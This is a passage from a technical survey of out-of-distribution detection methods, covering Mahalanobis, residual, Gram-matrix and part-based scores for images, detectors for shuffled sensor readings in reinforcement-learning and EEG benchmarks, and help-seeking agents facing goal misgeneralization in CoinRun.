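MD₀ is the distance from the average of all the training data, using a covariance matrix computed without regard to class. The unrelated features add about the same amount to both distances, so their contributions roughly cancel when one distance is subtracted from the other.

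| Input | Nearest-class distance | MD₀ | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0), a typical animal | 0 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| (3, 3), fur and wheels | 9 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| (0, 0), neither | 9 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

In a simulation with 1,024 features, only one of which distinguished the classes, subtraction raised AUROC from 0.83 to 1.00. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data and CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, it raised AUROC from 0.75 to 0.81.

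The subtraction can also hide a broken correlation. Suppose two of the unrelated features behave like the thermometers, with a correlation of 0.99 in every class. A disagreement of (1, −1) adds 200 to both distances, so the relative distance doesn't change. The relative score is therefore suited to detecting unfamiliar objects, but it misses a break in a correlation that all the classes share.

*MahaVar*, by Kim and Yoon (2026), combines the distance to the nearest class with the variance of the distances to all the classes. Normal inputs tend to be close to one class and far from the rest, so their distances vary more than those of unfamiliar inputs. For example, a typical animal is at distances 0 and 18 from the two class averages, while the object with fur and wheels is at distance 9 from both.

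### Which directions reveal an anomaly

The Mahalanobis score assumes that all classes have the same feature covariance. This assumption fits many networks poorly, yet the score often works. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, studied why in a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. They split its 512 features into principal components and trained simple classifiers on different subsets. The first 9 components gave 94.1 percent accuracy, the same as all 512. The remaining 503 gave 20.5 percent, compared with 10 percent for chance.

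The components that were nearly useless for classification were very useful for detecting OOD images. With house numbers as the OOD images, a Mahalanobis distance that ignored class and used only components 10 to 512 had an AUROC of 0.94, the same as with all the components. In a related test that first subtracted the class averages, components 10 to 512 again reached 0.94, while the first 9 reached 0.88.

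Confidence and this distance therefore respond to different things, and Kamoi and Kobayashi combined them. They tested a CIFAR-100 network on small ImageNet pictures, a kind of OOD image not used to tune the detector. ODIN, the confidence-based score, had an AUROC of 0.68, the Mahalanobis distance that ignores class had 0.74, and the combination had 0.86.

Ren and colleagues found the opposite pattern when CIFAR-100 was normal and CIFAR-10 was OOD. The two datasets differed along the 120 directions with the largest variance and looked alike along the rest. Removing the top directions made detection worse, and the distance that ignores class had an AUROC of 0.53.

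The two results are compatible because the experiments used different OOD images. House numbers are a different kind of picture from CIFAR-10 photographs and can be unusual in ways unrelated to the classes, whereas CIFAR-100 contains photographs similar to those in CIFAR-10 but of different objects. A broken correlation between two strongly correlated features lies in a low-variance direction by definition, so it might resemble the house-number case. But neither experiment tested a broken correlation, and variation in hundreds of unrelated low-variance directions could still obscure it.

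Which directions matter also depends on the network. In *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026) compared many pretrained image models. They added directions to the score one way starting with the largest variance, and the other way starting with the smallest. Some models needed only a few high-variance directions, and others needed most of them. One vision transformer did best using mainly its low-variance directions. Even a large average difference between normal and OOD images along many directions did not guarantee good detection.

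Janiak and colleagues found that, across existing models, the score tended to work better when the product of two properties of the normal data was smaller. One is the local intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways in which neighbouring examples differ. The other is how steeply the variance within classes falls from the direction where it is largest to the direction where it is smallest. They also used this correlation to change the features, replacing each feature vector z with z/‖z‖^β, which keeps its direction but changes its length. At β = 0.5 a vector of length 4 becomes length 2, and at β = 1 every vector has length 1. Choosing β from normal data alone, guided by the product of the two properties, usually gave better detection than fixing it at 0 or 1.

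### Gram matrices

The last layer records which features are present in an image but not where. Earlier layers of a convolutional network keep a map for each feature channel, showing how strongly it responds at each position. A Gram matrix records how strongly pairs of channels respond at the same positions. If the rows of F are the channels and the columns are the positions, then

G = F Fᵀ

Suppose one channel responds (1, 0, 2, 0) at four positions and another responds (2, 0, 1, 0). The off-diagonal entry is 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 4, and both diagonal entries are 5. If the second channel responds (0, 2, 0, 1) instead, the diagonal entries stay at 5 but the off-diagonal entry falls to 0, because each channel has the same set of values as before but the two no longer respond at the same positions.

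Sastry and Oore (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices*, record the smallest and largest value of each entry among training images that the network assigned to the same class. An entry within that range scores 0. Outside it, the score is

(min − value)/|min| if the value is too low, or (value − max)/|max| if it is too high

If the off-diagonal entry had ranged from 3 to 6 in training, a value of 0 would score 1. The detector adds up the scores in each layer, divides each total by its average on normal validation images, and adds the results. It also uses higher-order versions of the matrix, Gᵖ = (FᵖFᵖᵀ)^(1/p), with p from 1 to 10 and powers and roots taken entry by entry. Higher powers give strong responses more weight.

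On a ResNet, with the threshold set to accept 95 percent of normal CIFAR-10 images, the Gram method detected 97.6 percent of house numbers. Confidence detected 50.5 percent, and the Mahalanobis score detected 87.8 percent even though it had been tuned on OOD examples. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data, the Mahalanobis score did better, detecting 91.9 percent compared with 80.8 percent for the Gram method. Images closer to the training data were much harder to detect, and the Gram method caught only 33 percent of CIFAR-100 images when CIFAR-10 was the normal data.

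Most of the OOD images in these tests were unusual even one channel at a time, so detecting them did not require correlations between channels. Sastry and Oore tested the diagonal entries alone, which describe each channel separately, and detected an average of 95.4 percent of OOD images, excluding the comparisons between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The off-diagonal entries, which describe pairs of channels, detected 95.6 percent. Pairs helped more when the detector measured distance from an average instead of from a range, raising the average detection rate from 86.6 to 90.1 percent.

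The main experiments also save computation by summing each row of the Gram matrix and checking the range of the sum. This hardly changed the results, but it would make the method less sensitive to a single broken pair, because in a layer with 500 channels, one entry falling from 4 to 0 would barely change a row's sum.

### Residuals and ViM

ResNet-50 maps 2,048 features to 1,000 ImageNet logits, so at least 1,048 independent directions in the features have no effect on the logits. Similarly, the difference between the two readings doesn't affect the output of the thermometer classifier with weights (2, 2). A detector that uses the features can still measure changes in such directions.

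*ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) measures how far an input's features lie outside the main pattern of the training data. The method, virtual-logit matching, first shifts the features so that the logits no longer need a constant term. It then keeps the D directions in which the shifted training features are largest. The residual r is the part of a new input's features that lies outside those directions. *In or Out?* (2023), a study of how to evaluate detectors on ImageNet, follows the original advice by setting D to 1,000 for networks with at least 2,048 features, 512 for those with 768 to 2,047, and half the number of features for smaller ones.

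ViM then treats "none of the known classes" as an extra class, whose logit is proportional to the length of the residual:

l₀ = α‖r‖

ViM(x) = e^(l₀) / (e^(l₀) + Σᵢ e^(lᵢ))

The lᵢ are the network's ordinary logits. The constant α is the average largest logit in training divided by the average residual length, which puts the extra logit on the same scale as the others. Suppose these averages are 4 and 2, so α is 2. For an input with logits of 4 and 0, the classifier's own confidence is 98 percent, regardless of the residual. The extra class gets a probability of 0.50 if the residual has length 2 and 0.997 if it has length 5.

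Ranking inputs by ViM is the same as ranking them by α‖r‖ − log Σᵢ e^(lᵢ), the scaled residual minus the energy score. Wang and colleagues combine the residual with the energy score because the residual ignores class, which makes it weaker on OOD images that closely resemble a known class. On four sets of OOD images, ViM had an average AUROC of 0.909 with a large ImageNet network, compared with 0.866 for the best earlier method.

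The residual has the same weakness as the squared residual for tables, because it does not divide by the variance in each direction. In *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) write both scores as a distance of the form √((z − a)ᵀM(z − a)), where a is a reference point. Mahalanobis distance uses the inverse covariance for M, while the residual score uses a matrix that keeps only the minor directions and weights them equally. They point out that unusual training examples inflate the covariance, just as a few unrelated thermometer pairs would. Their method reduces the covariance along the part of each new input that lies in the minor directions, and it improved detection on most of the networks they tested.

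### CORE and the failure of Mahalanobis distance

*CORE*, by Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026), divides the features differently. If w is the weight vector of the class the network predicts, then

z∥ = (zᵀw/‖w‖²) w and z⊥ = z − z∥

The first part alone determines the logit of the predicted class, though the second part, z⊥, can affect the logits of other classes. For each class, CORE averages z⊥ over training examples to get a typical direction. It then measures the cosine between that direction and a new input's z⊥, standardises this cosine and the energy score, and adds them.

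Yang and colleagues compared 17 scores on two networks trained on CIFAR-100 (ResNet-18 and a WideResNet) and three trained on ImageNet. ViT and Swin are transformers and the other three are convolutional. The table gives the AUROC averaged over eight OOD datasets for each network:

| Score | ResNet-18 | WideResNet | ResNet-50 | ViT | Swin | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
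| Mahalanobis | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Mahalanobis, features scaled to length 1 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| ViM | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| ComboOOD | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| CORE | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.85 |

ComboOOD is an older method that adds a Mahalanobis distance to a nearest-neighbour distance. When Yang and colleagues tested the two parts separately, the Mahalanobis part had an AUROC of 0.50 on convolutional features, no better than chance. Other versions of Mahalanobis distance did better in the same comparison. The standard version scored between 0.64 and 0.78 on the three convolutional networks, and scaling every feature vector to length 1 raised this to between 0.81 and 0.83. The failure seems to come from how the features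 vary in length and how the method uses them, not from convolution itself.

Limited data also accounts for part of the variation between methods. For the ImageNet networks, each detector had only about 13 training images per class. With the full training set, nearest neighbours on ViT improved from 0.45 to 0.78, while CORE changed by less than 0.01.

CORE measures how closely features that don't affect the predicted logit point in the usual direction for the class, but it doesn't test the correlations among them. If these features normally have a length of 10 in that direction, a deviation of 1 at right angles to it lowers the cosine only from 1 to 0.995, even if such a deviation almost never occurred in training. Mahalanobis distance would give that rare deviation far more weight.

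### Familiar parts in unfamiliar combinations

A cup with its handle on the inside contains only familiar parts. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CoOD, a detector for such cases. CoOD uses CLIP, a pretrained model that measures how well an image matches a text description. A language model lists the visible parts of each class. CoOD then locates each part in the image and blurs everything else before computing that part's features.

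The first of its two scores, the Component Shift Score, checks whether the parts look right:

CSS(x) = max over classes y of P(y | x) × the average of P(p | x_yp) over the parts p of class y

P(y | x) is the probability that the whole image shows class y, and P(p | x_yp) is the probability that the region assigned to part p shows that part. Suppose an image has a 0.9 probability of showing a basket, but the regions assigned to "body" and "handle" have probabilities of only 0.2 and 0.8 of showing those parts. The mean of the part probabilities is 0.5, so the score for the basket class is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.

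The Compositional Consistency Score checks whether the parts are in the right places. CoOD picks a few points on each part and pairs them with similar points in a reference image from the training set. It then finds the shift, rotation, stretch or shear that best lines up the two sets of points. Each pair contributes

e^(−d²) × (similarity of the two points' features)

where d is the distance that remains between them after alignment, and the score is the average over all pairs. Moving or turning the whole cup does not lower the score, because the alignment corrects for it. Moving the handle relative to the cup does. CoOD adds a weighted version of this score to the first one, and a low total suggests an OOD image.

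Liu and colleagues tested unfamiliar combinations in two ways. They used an image generator to draw objects with a part in an impossible position, and they regrouped ImageNet classes that have similar parts in different arrangements. These are AUROCs:

| Score | Generated objects | Regrouped ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| ViM | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| CoOD without locating parts | 0.81 | 0.65 |
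| CoOD | 0.94 | 0.75 |

The result on generated objects is more impressive but harder to interpret. The simplified version of CoOD, which uses the names of the parts but not their positions, still scored 0.81, so the generated pictures may differ from photographs in style or in how their parts look, not just in arrangement. On the regrouped classes, which are real photographs, the full method beat every alternative, but only moderately. At a threshold that accepts 95 percent of normal images, it accepted 67 percent of the OOD ones.

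CoOD was much better at telling apart similar bird species, with an AUROC of 0.95, while most existing methods scored below 0.80. But it is slow, processing 1.5 images a second on one graphics card, compared with 89 for a basic CLIP score. It can detect a misplaced handle, but because it deliberately suppresses the background, it is not designed to detect a familiar boat in a car park.

### Choosing a score for a network

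No score was best on every network in these comparisons. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) tested this with 22 scores and four image datasets. It divided OOD images into near, middle and far groups by their similarity to the training data, and identified the scores that were statistically tied for best in each group.

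On a convolutional network, the energy score and the largest logit did best on near OOD images. As images became less similar to the training data, more of the best scores used distances to class prototypes, decision boundaries or neighbouring examples. On fine-tuned vision transformers, reconstruction errors and residual scores such as ViM were among the best in every group of images.

Scaling features to length 1 improved the Mahalanobis score in 93 percent of comparisons on the convolutional network and 61 percent on the transformer, though the scaled score was rarely the best overall. On ImageNet networks, the scaled score was best in 34 percent of cases, more often than any other score, while the unscaled score was best in 6 percent. The scaled score is therefore a reasonable starting point for a large ImageNet network. CORE and MahaVar both report improvements on it, but Yang and colleagues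 did not include MahaVar in their comparison.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also tried to use how tightly a network's classes cluster to predict which scores would work. Predictions learned on one convolutional network transferred well to another, where their average shortfall from the best possible choice was 55 to 80 percent smaller than that of the best single score. They did not transfer to fine-tuned transformers or to a collection of 47 ImageNet models, where a random shortlist of the same size did about as well as the predicted one.

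In their experiments, removing the low-variance directions from the convolutional network's features improved the Mahalanobis score in 50 of 64 comparisons. An engineer who tunes a detector on standard OOD benchmarks may therefore discard the directions in which a broken correlation between two features would show up. A test set that combines familiar features in new ways, such as known objects on swapped backgrounds, would reveal the loss.

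### Cues the network has discarded

No detector can recover information that is missing from the features it examines. Suppose the thermometers' correlation falls from 0.99 to zero, and a detector sees only what a network's last layer has kept. The table gives the best AUROC that any score can achieve on a single pair:

| What the layer keeps | Best AUROC |
|---|---|
| Both readings | 0.94 |
| Only their sum | 0.61 |
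| Only thermometer A | 0.50 |

In the last case, A has the same distribution before and after the break, so even a large batch of inputs would show nothing unusual. Mahalanobis distances, residuals and Gram matrices all miss the break.

A network may weaken a cue instead of removing it. For example, a layer might keep the sum but shrink the difference to a tenth of its size. An exact Mahalanobis distance doesn't change, because dividing by the variance undoes the shrinking. But if an engineer has added even 0.01 to each variance for stability, the difference's contribution at (1, −1) falls from 200 to about 4. The residual score also shrinks to a tenth of its size.

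Long training can push a network in this direction through neural collapse, in which the features of images in each class move towards the class average. Kim and Yoon use neural collapse to explain MahaVar. If the collapse were complete for new images too, every waterbird would produce the same features whatever its background, and no test on those features could detect a change of background. Complete collapse is rare in practice, and Kamoi and Kobayashi's result shows how much unused information can remain in the features.

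Discarding information can even improve results on standard benchmarks. Ren and colleagues used a pretrained vision transformer to distinguish CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10. Fine-tuning the network on CIFAR-100 raised the AUROC of the ordinary Mahalanobis score from 0.67 to 0.94. They suggest that fine-tuning removed features that did not help to distinguish the classes. Removing these features makes new objects easier to detect, but a broken correlation that involves any of them becomes undetectable.

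Earlier layers may still contain the missing cue. Sastry and Oore found earlier layers more useful than later ones for detecting OOD images in every combination of network and dataset they tested. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* combines Mahalanobis scores from all layers, but requires examples of anomalies to set each layer's weight. Early layers also describe edges and textures more than objects, so they may not represent the broken relationship.

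A second network trained for a different purpose can supply features that the classifier has dropped. CLIP was not trained specifically for CIFAR-10, but the relative Mahalanobis score computed on its features distinguished CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 with an AUROC of 0.91, slightly above the 0.90 from a network trained on CIFAR-10.

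## Broken correlations in sensor data and control tasks

A control agent receives its sensor readings as a short list of numbers, so a detector can check their correlations directly instead of relying on the features a network has retained. But each sensor's reading also tends to be close to its previous one. If the test data breaks both this continuity and the correlations between sensors, a high detection score does not show which change the detector responded to.

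### Shuffled readings from a lunar lander

*OOD-RL-Bench*, the test suite that shuffles recorded readings across time, uses LunarLander, a simulation in which an agent has to land a spacecraft. At each step the agent receives eight readings: the spacecraft's horizontal and vertical position, horizontal and vertical velocity, tilt, rate of turn, and a flag for each leg that is 1 when the leg touches the ground. The agent then fires one of three engines or none.

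Mittag and colleagues fit eight detectors to 30 normal runs and test them on nine kinds of fault, with 20 runs for each. A run lasts up to 500 steps, and the fault begins a third of the way through. For the correlation break, a severity setting determines how many of the eight readings they shuffle from that point on. They alter the recording after the run ends, so the agent flies with correct readings. The test therefore measures whether a detector can find the break but not how the break would affect the landing.

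| Detector | Anomaly score |
|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | Distance of the current readings from the training average, scaled by the training covariance |
| Density estimation | How rare readings like the current ones were in training |
| Autoencoder | Error in rebuilding the current readings |
| Time-series features | How unusual the mean, spread, slope and similar statistics are over a window of recent steps |
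| PEDM (probabilistic ensemble dynamics model) | Smallest error among many next states sampled from an ensemble of prediction models |
| Ensemble disagreement | Spread of several models' predictions of the next state |
| CUSUM (cumulative sum) | Running total of deviations from the training average |
| Lyapunov divergence | How quickly the run moves away from similar stretches of normal runs |

Time-series features detected the correlation break with an AUROC of 0.999. At a threshold that caught 95 percent of the shuffled steps, they flagged almost no normal steps and raised an alarm at the first shuffled one. Mahalanobis distance averaged an AUROC of only 0.649 across the nine faults and did not score highest on any of them. Mittag and colleagues suggest that Mahalanobis distance is unsuited to detecting the correlation break and to data that are far from normally distributed.

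### Comparing scores at the same point in a run

A lander's readings at touchdown differ from its readings high above the ground, so anomaly scores can rise late in a run even when nothing is wrong. If an evaluation compares the steps after a fault with the steps before it, this drift counts as successful detection.

Mittag and colleagues measured the drift by taking normal runs and labelling the last two thirds of each as faulty. A detector that responds only to faults should have an AUROC of 0.5 on this test. Lyapunov divergence scored 0.81, and five of the other seven detectors scored between 0.64 and 0.68.

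The main results therefore use matched-time scoring, which compares each score after the fault starts to the score at the same step of a matching run without the fault. For the correlation break, the matching run is the original recording. With this scoring, the average AUROC of Lyapunov divergence over the nine faults fell from 0.90 to 0.54, so most of its apparent success came from drift. PEDM's average fell only from 0.94 to 0.87.

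A high matched-time AUROC does not guarantee a useful alarm, because an operator has no fault-free copy of the current run to compare against. PEDM had the highest average AUROC of the eight detectors but the slowest alarm. With the threshold set at the highest score on held-out normal data, its alarm took an average of 272 of the 334 remaining steps to go off.

### The same break in five environments

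Results from one trained agent in one environment are weak evidence. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, extended the comparison to 15 detectors and six environments, with ten separately trained agents in each. Before running any detector, they chose five severity levels for each fault based on how much it changed the recorded data. They excluded the correlation break from Acrobot, a swinging two-part arm with only six readings, because it did not produce five distinct levels there.

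Of the other environments, HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid are simulated bodies that learn to walk or run. Breakout is a simple video game, and its detectors receive 128 numbers, each a random weighted sum of the pixels in four successive frames. The table gives matched-time AUROC for the correlation break, averaged over the five levels:

| Detector | LunarLander | HalfCheetah | Ant | Humanoid | Breakout |
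|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of readings | 8 | 17 | 27 | 45 | 128 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.600 | 0.816 | 0.788 | 0.906 | 0.898 |
| Density estimation | 0.647 | 0.705 | 0.668 | 0.531 | 0.654 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.668 | 0.835 | 0.776 | 0.807 | 0.907 |
| Forward prediction error | 0.898 | 0.909 | 0.842 | 0.912 | 0.929 |
| PEDM | 0.932 | 0.943 | 0.880 | 0.957 | 0.881 |
| Time-series features | 0.940 | 0.794 | 0.819 | 0.836 | 0.787 |
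| DEXTER | 0.886 | 0.785 | 0.755 | 0.757 | 0.668 |

The levels are relative to the largest possible effect in each environment, so the columns differ in difficulty. Rankings within a column are more informative than comparisons between columns.

Forward prediction error measures how far the actual next state is from the one a single model predicts from the current state and action. It beat Mahalanobis distance, density estimation and ensemble disagreement in every environment. It is the only one of the four that makes this comparison, so it can respond to a sudden jump in a reading as well as to an unusual combination of readings.

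The ranking of the other three methods varies by task. Mahalanobis distance does worst on LunarLander but almost matches forward prediction error on Humanoid. The shape of the data probably explains part of this. On LunarLander, two readings can only be 0 or 1, and states in flight differ from states on the ground, so a single ellipse describes the data poorly. Density estimation can fit such shapes. On Humanoid, many joints move together as the body walks, so a shuffled reading conflicts with several others, a pattern that Mahalanobis distance is well suited to detect.

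With many readings, density estimation can miss a broken relationship for the same reason nearest-neighbour methods can, which would explain why it performed close to chance on Humanoid. The number of readings is not the whole explanation, because density estimation did better on Breakout, which has 128 readings. Those readings all describe the same few moving objects, so they probably vary in far fewer than 128 independent ways.

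Ensemble disagreement depends on how the models extrapolate. If they all extrapolate to an unusual combination of inputs in the same way, their predictions will agree, as with the regularised networks that all ignored the difference between the thermometers. This may be why disagreement scored 0.10 lower than Mahalanobis distance on Humanoid.

CUSUM, which the table omits, scored between 0.37 and 0.48, below chance in all five environments. It adds up deviations in the same direction, and normal readings often stay above or below average for many steps. Its scores are probably low because shuffling breaks up these stretches, so the deviations cancel. An operator watching only CUSUM would see its total fall when the readings became scrambled.

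### Jumpy readings or broken relationships

Shuffling can be easy to detect even with a single sensor. Suppose successive readings from thermometer A have a correlation of 0.99. By the same calculation as for the gap between two thermometers, the change from one step to the next has a standard deviation of 0.14. Shuffling makes successive readings almost unrelated and raises this standard deviation to 1.41. Over a window of 20 steps, the average squared change rises from about 0.02 to about 2, which is enough to separate shuffled windows from normal ones almost perfectly. The AUROC of 0.999 on LunarLander is therefore no evidence that time-series features detected a broken relationship between sensors.

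Some of the 15 detectors in the follow-up can help separate the two explanations. Mahalanobis distance and density estimation score one state at a time, so the order of the states does not affect them. Shuffling also leaves each reading with the same set of values, so these detectors can beat chance only because the readings occur in unusual combinations. DEXTER instead computes time-series features for each reading separately and scores each reading with its own anomaly detector, so its success must come almost entirely from the lost time order.

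On LunarLander, DEXTER reached an AUROC of 0.886, compared with 0.600 for Mahalanobis distance and 0.647 for density estimation. The detectors probably picked up mostly jumpiness there. On Humanoid, Mahalanobis distance reached 0.906 and DEXTER 0.757, and the gap was larger on Breakout. In those two environments, unusual combinations of inputs were a strong signal by themselves. The comparison is inexact because a low AUROC can also mean that a detector used its information poorly. LunarLander's readings may contain more evidence of broken relationships than the ellipse fitted by Mahalanobis distance can capture.

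The score for time-series features also dropped, from 0.940 on LunarLander to about 0.8 elsewhere. A running body's joints swing quickly, so large changes from one step to the next may be more normal for it than for a lander.

A cleaner test, which none of the nine faults provides, would replace one sensor's recording with the same sensor's recording from another normal run. The replacement would have a realistic time course and ordinary values, but it would not match the other sensors.

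The effect of shuffling also depends on whether the sensors share one permutation or each have their own. If thermometers A and B shared a permutation, their readings would move to new times in pairs. Every pair would be one that had already occurred, and the correlation would still be 0.99. Neither paper specifies which kind of shuffling the injector performs.

The Humanoid results suggest that each reading was shuffled with its own permutation. If the strongest level shuffled all 45 readings with a shared permutation, it would only reorder whole states, and Mahalanobis distance would have an AUROC of 0.5 at that level. Its average over the five levels is 0.906, so it would need to average 1.01 over the other four, but AUROC cannot exceed 1. This argument assumes that the strongest level shuffles every reading, which is likely because Mittag and colleagues set this level at the largest effect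 they could achieve.

### Smoothing, actions and delayed readings

The follow-up also introduces a new detector, ACTI (action-conditioned transition irreversibility). One model predicts the next state from the current state and action, and another predicts the current state from the next state and the same action. ACTI subtracts the log-likelihood of the actual transition under the backward model from its log-likelihood under the forward model. It then measures how far this difference is from its normal value at that step of a run and averages the result over the last 20 steps:

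zₜ = |iₜ − μ(t)| / σ(t)

ACTI score = the average of the last 20 values of zₜ

Here iₜ is the difference in log-likelihoods, and μ(t) and σ(t) are its mean and standard deviation at step t of normal runs.

For the correlation break, ACTI had an AUROC between 0.956 and 0.99 in all five environments, higher than any other detector in the table. But the comparison between forward and backward models does not seem to be the reason. Mittag and colleagues built a version with only the forward model and the same calibration and averaging. On the four faults they could test in all six environments, which do not include the correlation break, this version's AUROC did not differ significantly from ACTI's, and its alarm went off about two steps sooner. They recommend the simpler version. At the middle fault level, averaging over 20 steps instead of using one raised AUROC by 0.040, while calibrating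 each step separately added 0.009.

Averaging should also help with broken correlations, since two unrelated thermometers may agree by chance once but are unlikely to do so for 20 steps. However, it delayed the alarm by about four steps on average in the same test.

Including actions made little difference when the broken relationships were between sensors. A version of ACTI that ignores actions scored 0.955 on LunarLander, compared with 0.956 for the full method, and the two tied on HalfCheetah. Including actions raised the score on Ant from 0.948 to 0.961.

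The agent's actions can matter more when readings arrive late. To simulate this delay, Mittag and colleagues replace each state with one from up to ten steps earlier and leave the recorded actions unchanged. The readings all move together, so they still agree with each other and change smoothly, but they no longer match the actions. On LunarLander, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.504 and the version of ACTI without actions had 0.517. PEDM, which does use actions, did best with 0.733. A detector has to include the actions to find this kind of break, and even then detection is difficult.

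An early trial with one trained agent, which compared steps within the same run, suggested that using actions raised AUROC by about 0.09. With matched-time scoring and ten agents per environment, the average gain was only 0.010.

### Shuffled electrodes in brain recordings

Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages from electrodes on the scalp. In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, Bomatter and Gouk (2026) shuffle the order of the electrode channels. Each signal keeps its own time course, but the model receives it as if it came from a different place on the head. This could happen if someone plugged electrodes into the wrong sockets.

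The test avoids jumpy readings but is not a pure correlation break either. For example, eye blinks can appear in a channel that should record signals from the back of the head, which changes the channel's own distribution as well as its relationship to its neighbours.

Bomatter and Gouk trained a classifier to distinguish normal from abnormal EEGs, using two-second, 19-channel segments from TUAB, a hospital dataset of more than 2,300 people. They then shuffled two, about half, or all of the channels. Some detectors of unfamiliar data used the classifier's output or features. Others used a generative model, which learned without labels what EEG recordings look like.

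The most successful of these, Signal in the Noise (SITN), uses a model that turns random noise into realistic recordings. Running the model backwards turns a recording into noise. If the recording resembles the training data, the result should look like independent draws from a normal distribution. SITN tests whether it does. The table gives AUROC for distinguishing shuffled segments from the originals:

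| Score | Two channels | Half the channels | All channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier confidence | 0.549 | 0.553 | 0.526 |
| Energy | 0.494 | 0.431 | 0.391 |
| Mahalanobis distance on classifier features | 0.583 | 0.741 | 0.775 |
| Likelihood under the generative model | 0.607 | 0.793 | 0.823 |
| SITN | 0.754 | 0.924 | 0.942 |

Confidence detected shuffled recordings at close to chance, however many channels were shuffled. The energy score got worse as more channels were shuffled, so the classifier tended to produce stronger evidence for its answers on shuffled recordings than on intact ones. The Mahalanobis scores show that its features still contained some information about the broken correlations.

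The results were similar on CAUEEG, a dataset of 1,122 people whom neurologists had diagnosed as normal, mildly impaired or having dementia. With all channels shuffled, confidence had an AUROC of 0.408, while SITN had 0.968. DoSE, a method that combines several statistics from the generative model, did slightly better, at 0.982.

Some of these scores work only for certain changes. When Bomatter and Gouk resampled the TUAB recordings at twice the usual rate, which made them look smoother to the model, likelihood had an AUROC of 0.143 because the generative model gave the smoother signals a higher likelihood than the real ones. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.285 after they filtered out slow brain activity. SITN scored 0.989 and 0.872 on the same two tests.

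Confidence was still useful for finding ordinary recordings that the classifier was likely to get wrong. Bomatter and Gouk built a system that refuses to answer if SITN finds the recording unusual or if confidence is low, and tested it on a mixture of normal and resampled segments:

| Reason to refuse | Share answered | Accuracy of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 67.5% |
| Low confidence | 89.2% | 69.3% |
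| Unusual recording | 49.5% | 80.7% |
| Either | 43.7% | 84.1% |

On normal segments alone, refusing when confidence was low raised accuracy from 80.5 to 83.8 percent, while SITN had almost no effect. The two tests therefore prevented different errors. Bomatter and Gouk tested the system on data with the wrong sampling rate, not shuffled channels, so this experiment does not show how much the system would help when electrodes are swapped.

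### A coin in the wrong place

Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* points out that researchers have widely studied how to detect distribution shift in image classification, but less so in agents. Detection is harder for an agent because its uncertainty has to rise before it acts on the wrong cue.

In CoinRun, a simple video game, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an experiment in which the coin is always at the right end of the training levels, next to a wall. An agent can therefore get every reward by running to the wall. In the test levels, the coin is somewhere else, and the agent often runs past it to the end.

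*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports the same failure and a simple remedy, which was to break the correlation slightly during training. When the training levels placed the coin anywhere in the last 20 percent of the level, the agent learned to collect coins wherever they were.

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested whether an agent trained without this remedy could avoid the mistake by asking for help when it was uncertain. The helper was a second agent, trained on levels with randomly placed coins, which chose the next move whenever the first agent asked. They measured uncertainty in five ways, including the probability of the most likely action and the entropy of the action probabilities. Over 1,000 test levels, the agent always collected more coins when it asked for help than when it never asked, and the five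 measures did not differ significantly.

But the requests mostly came too late. The agent asked most often at the wall on the far right, after it had missed the coin, and rarely at the coin itself. Trinh and colleagues found this by examining the agent's runs and did not measure uncertainty step by step around the coin. Still, the pattern suggests that uncertainty usually rose after the mistake.

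One possible reason is that every successful training run ended when the agent touched the coin beside the wall, so the agent had hardly ever been at the wall with the game still running. It could be uncertain there because the situation was new, whether or not it had learned anything about coins.

Trinh and colleagues also tried Deep SVDD, a detector that learns to map normal inputs close to a central point and flags inputs that land far from it. On raw images, it did only slightly better than the action probabilities, perhaps because the coin covers so few pixels. It did better on the agent's internal features, but its requests had no visible connection to the coin.

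Asking at random worked about as well as Deep SVDD and clearly better than using the action probabilities. Random requests are spread over the whole level, so some come before the agent passes the coin. Asking for help can therefore improve an agent's results even if the requests contain no information about what has changed.

Trinh and colleagues tested whether better timing was possible by training two controllers on the test levels to decide when to call the helper. A deployed system could not normally do this because it would need the new conditions in advance. The controller given the raw image called for help 11.4 percent of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The controller given only the agent's features called for help 6.1 percent of the time when the coin was present and 13.4 percent when it was absent. It seemed to respond to ledges, where the agent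 might jump over a coin.

Both controllers did much better than the other methods, but only the one that received the raw image appeared to use the coin. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features probably do not represent the coin. If so, the agent has discarded a cue, like a network that keeps only the reading from thermometer A.

### Asking for help in other environments

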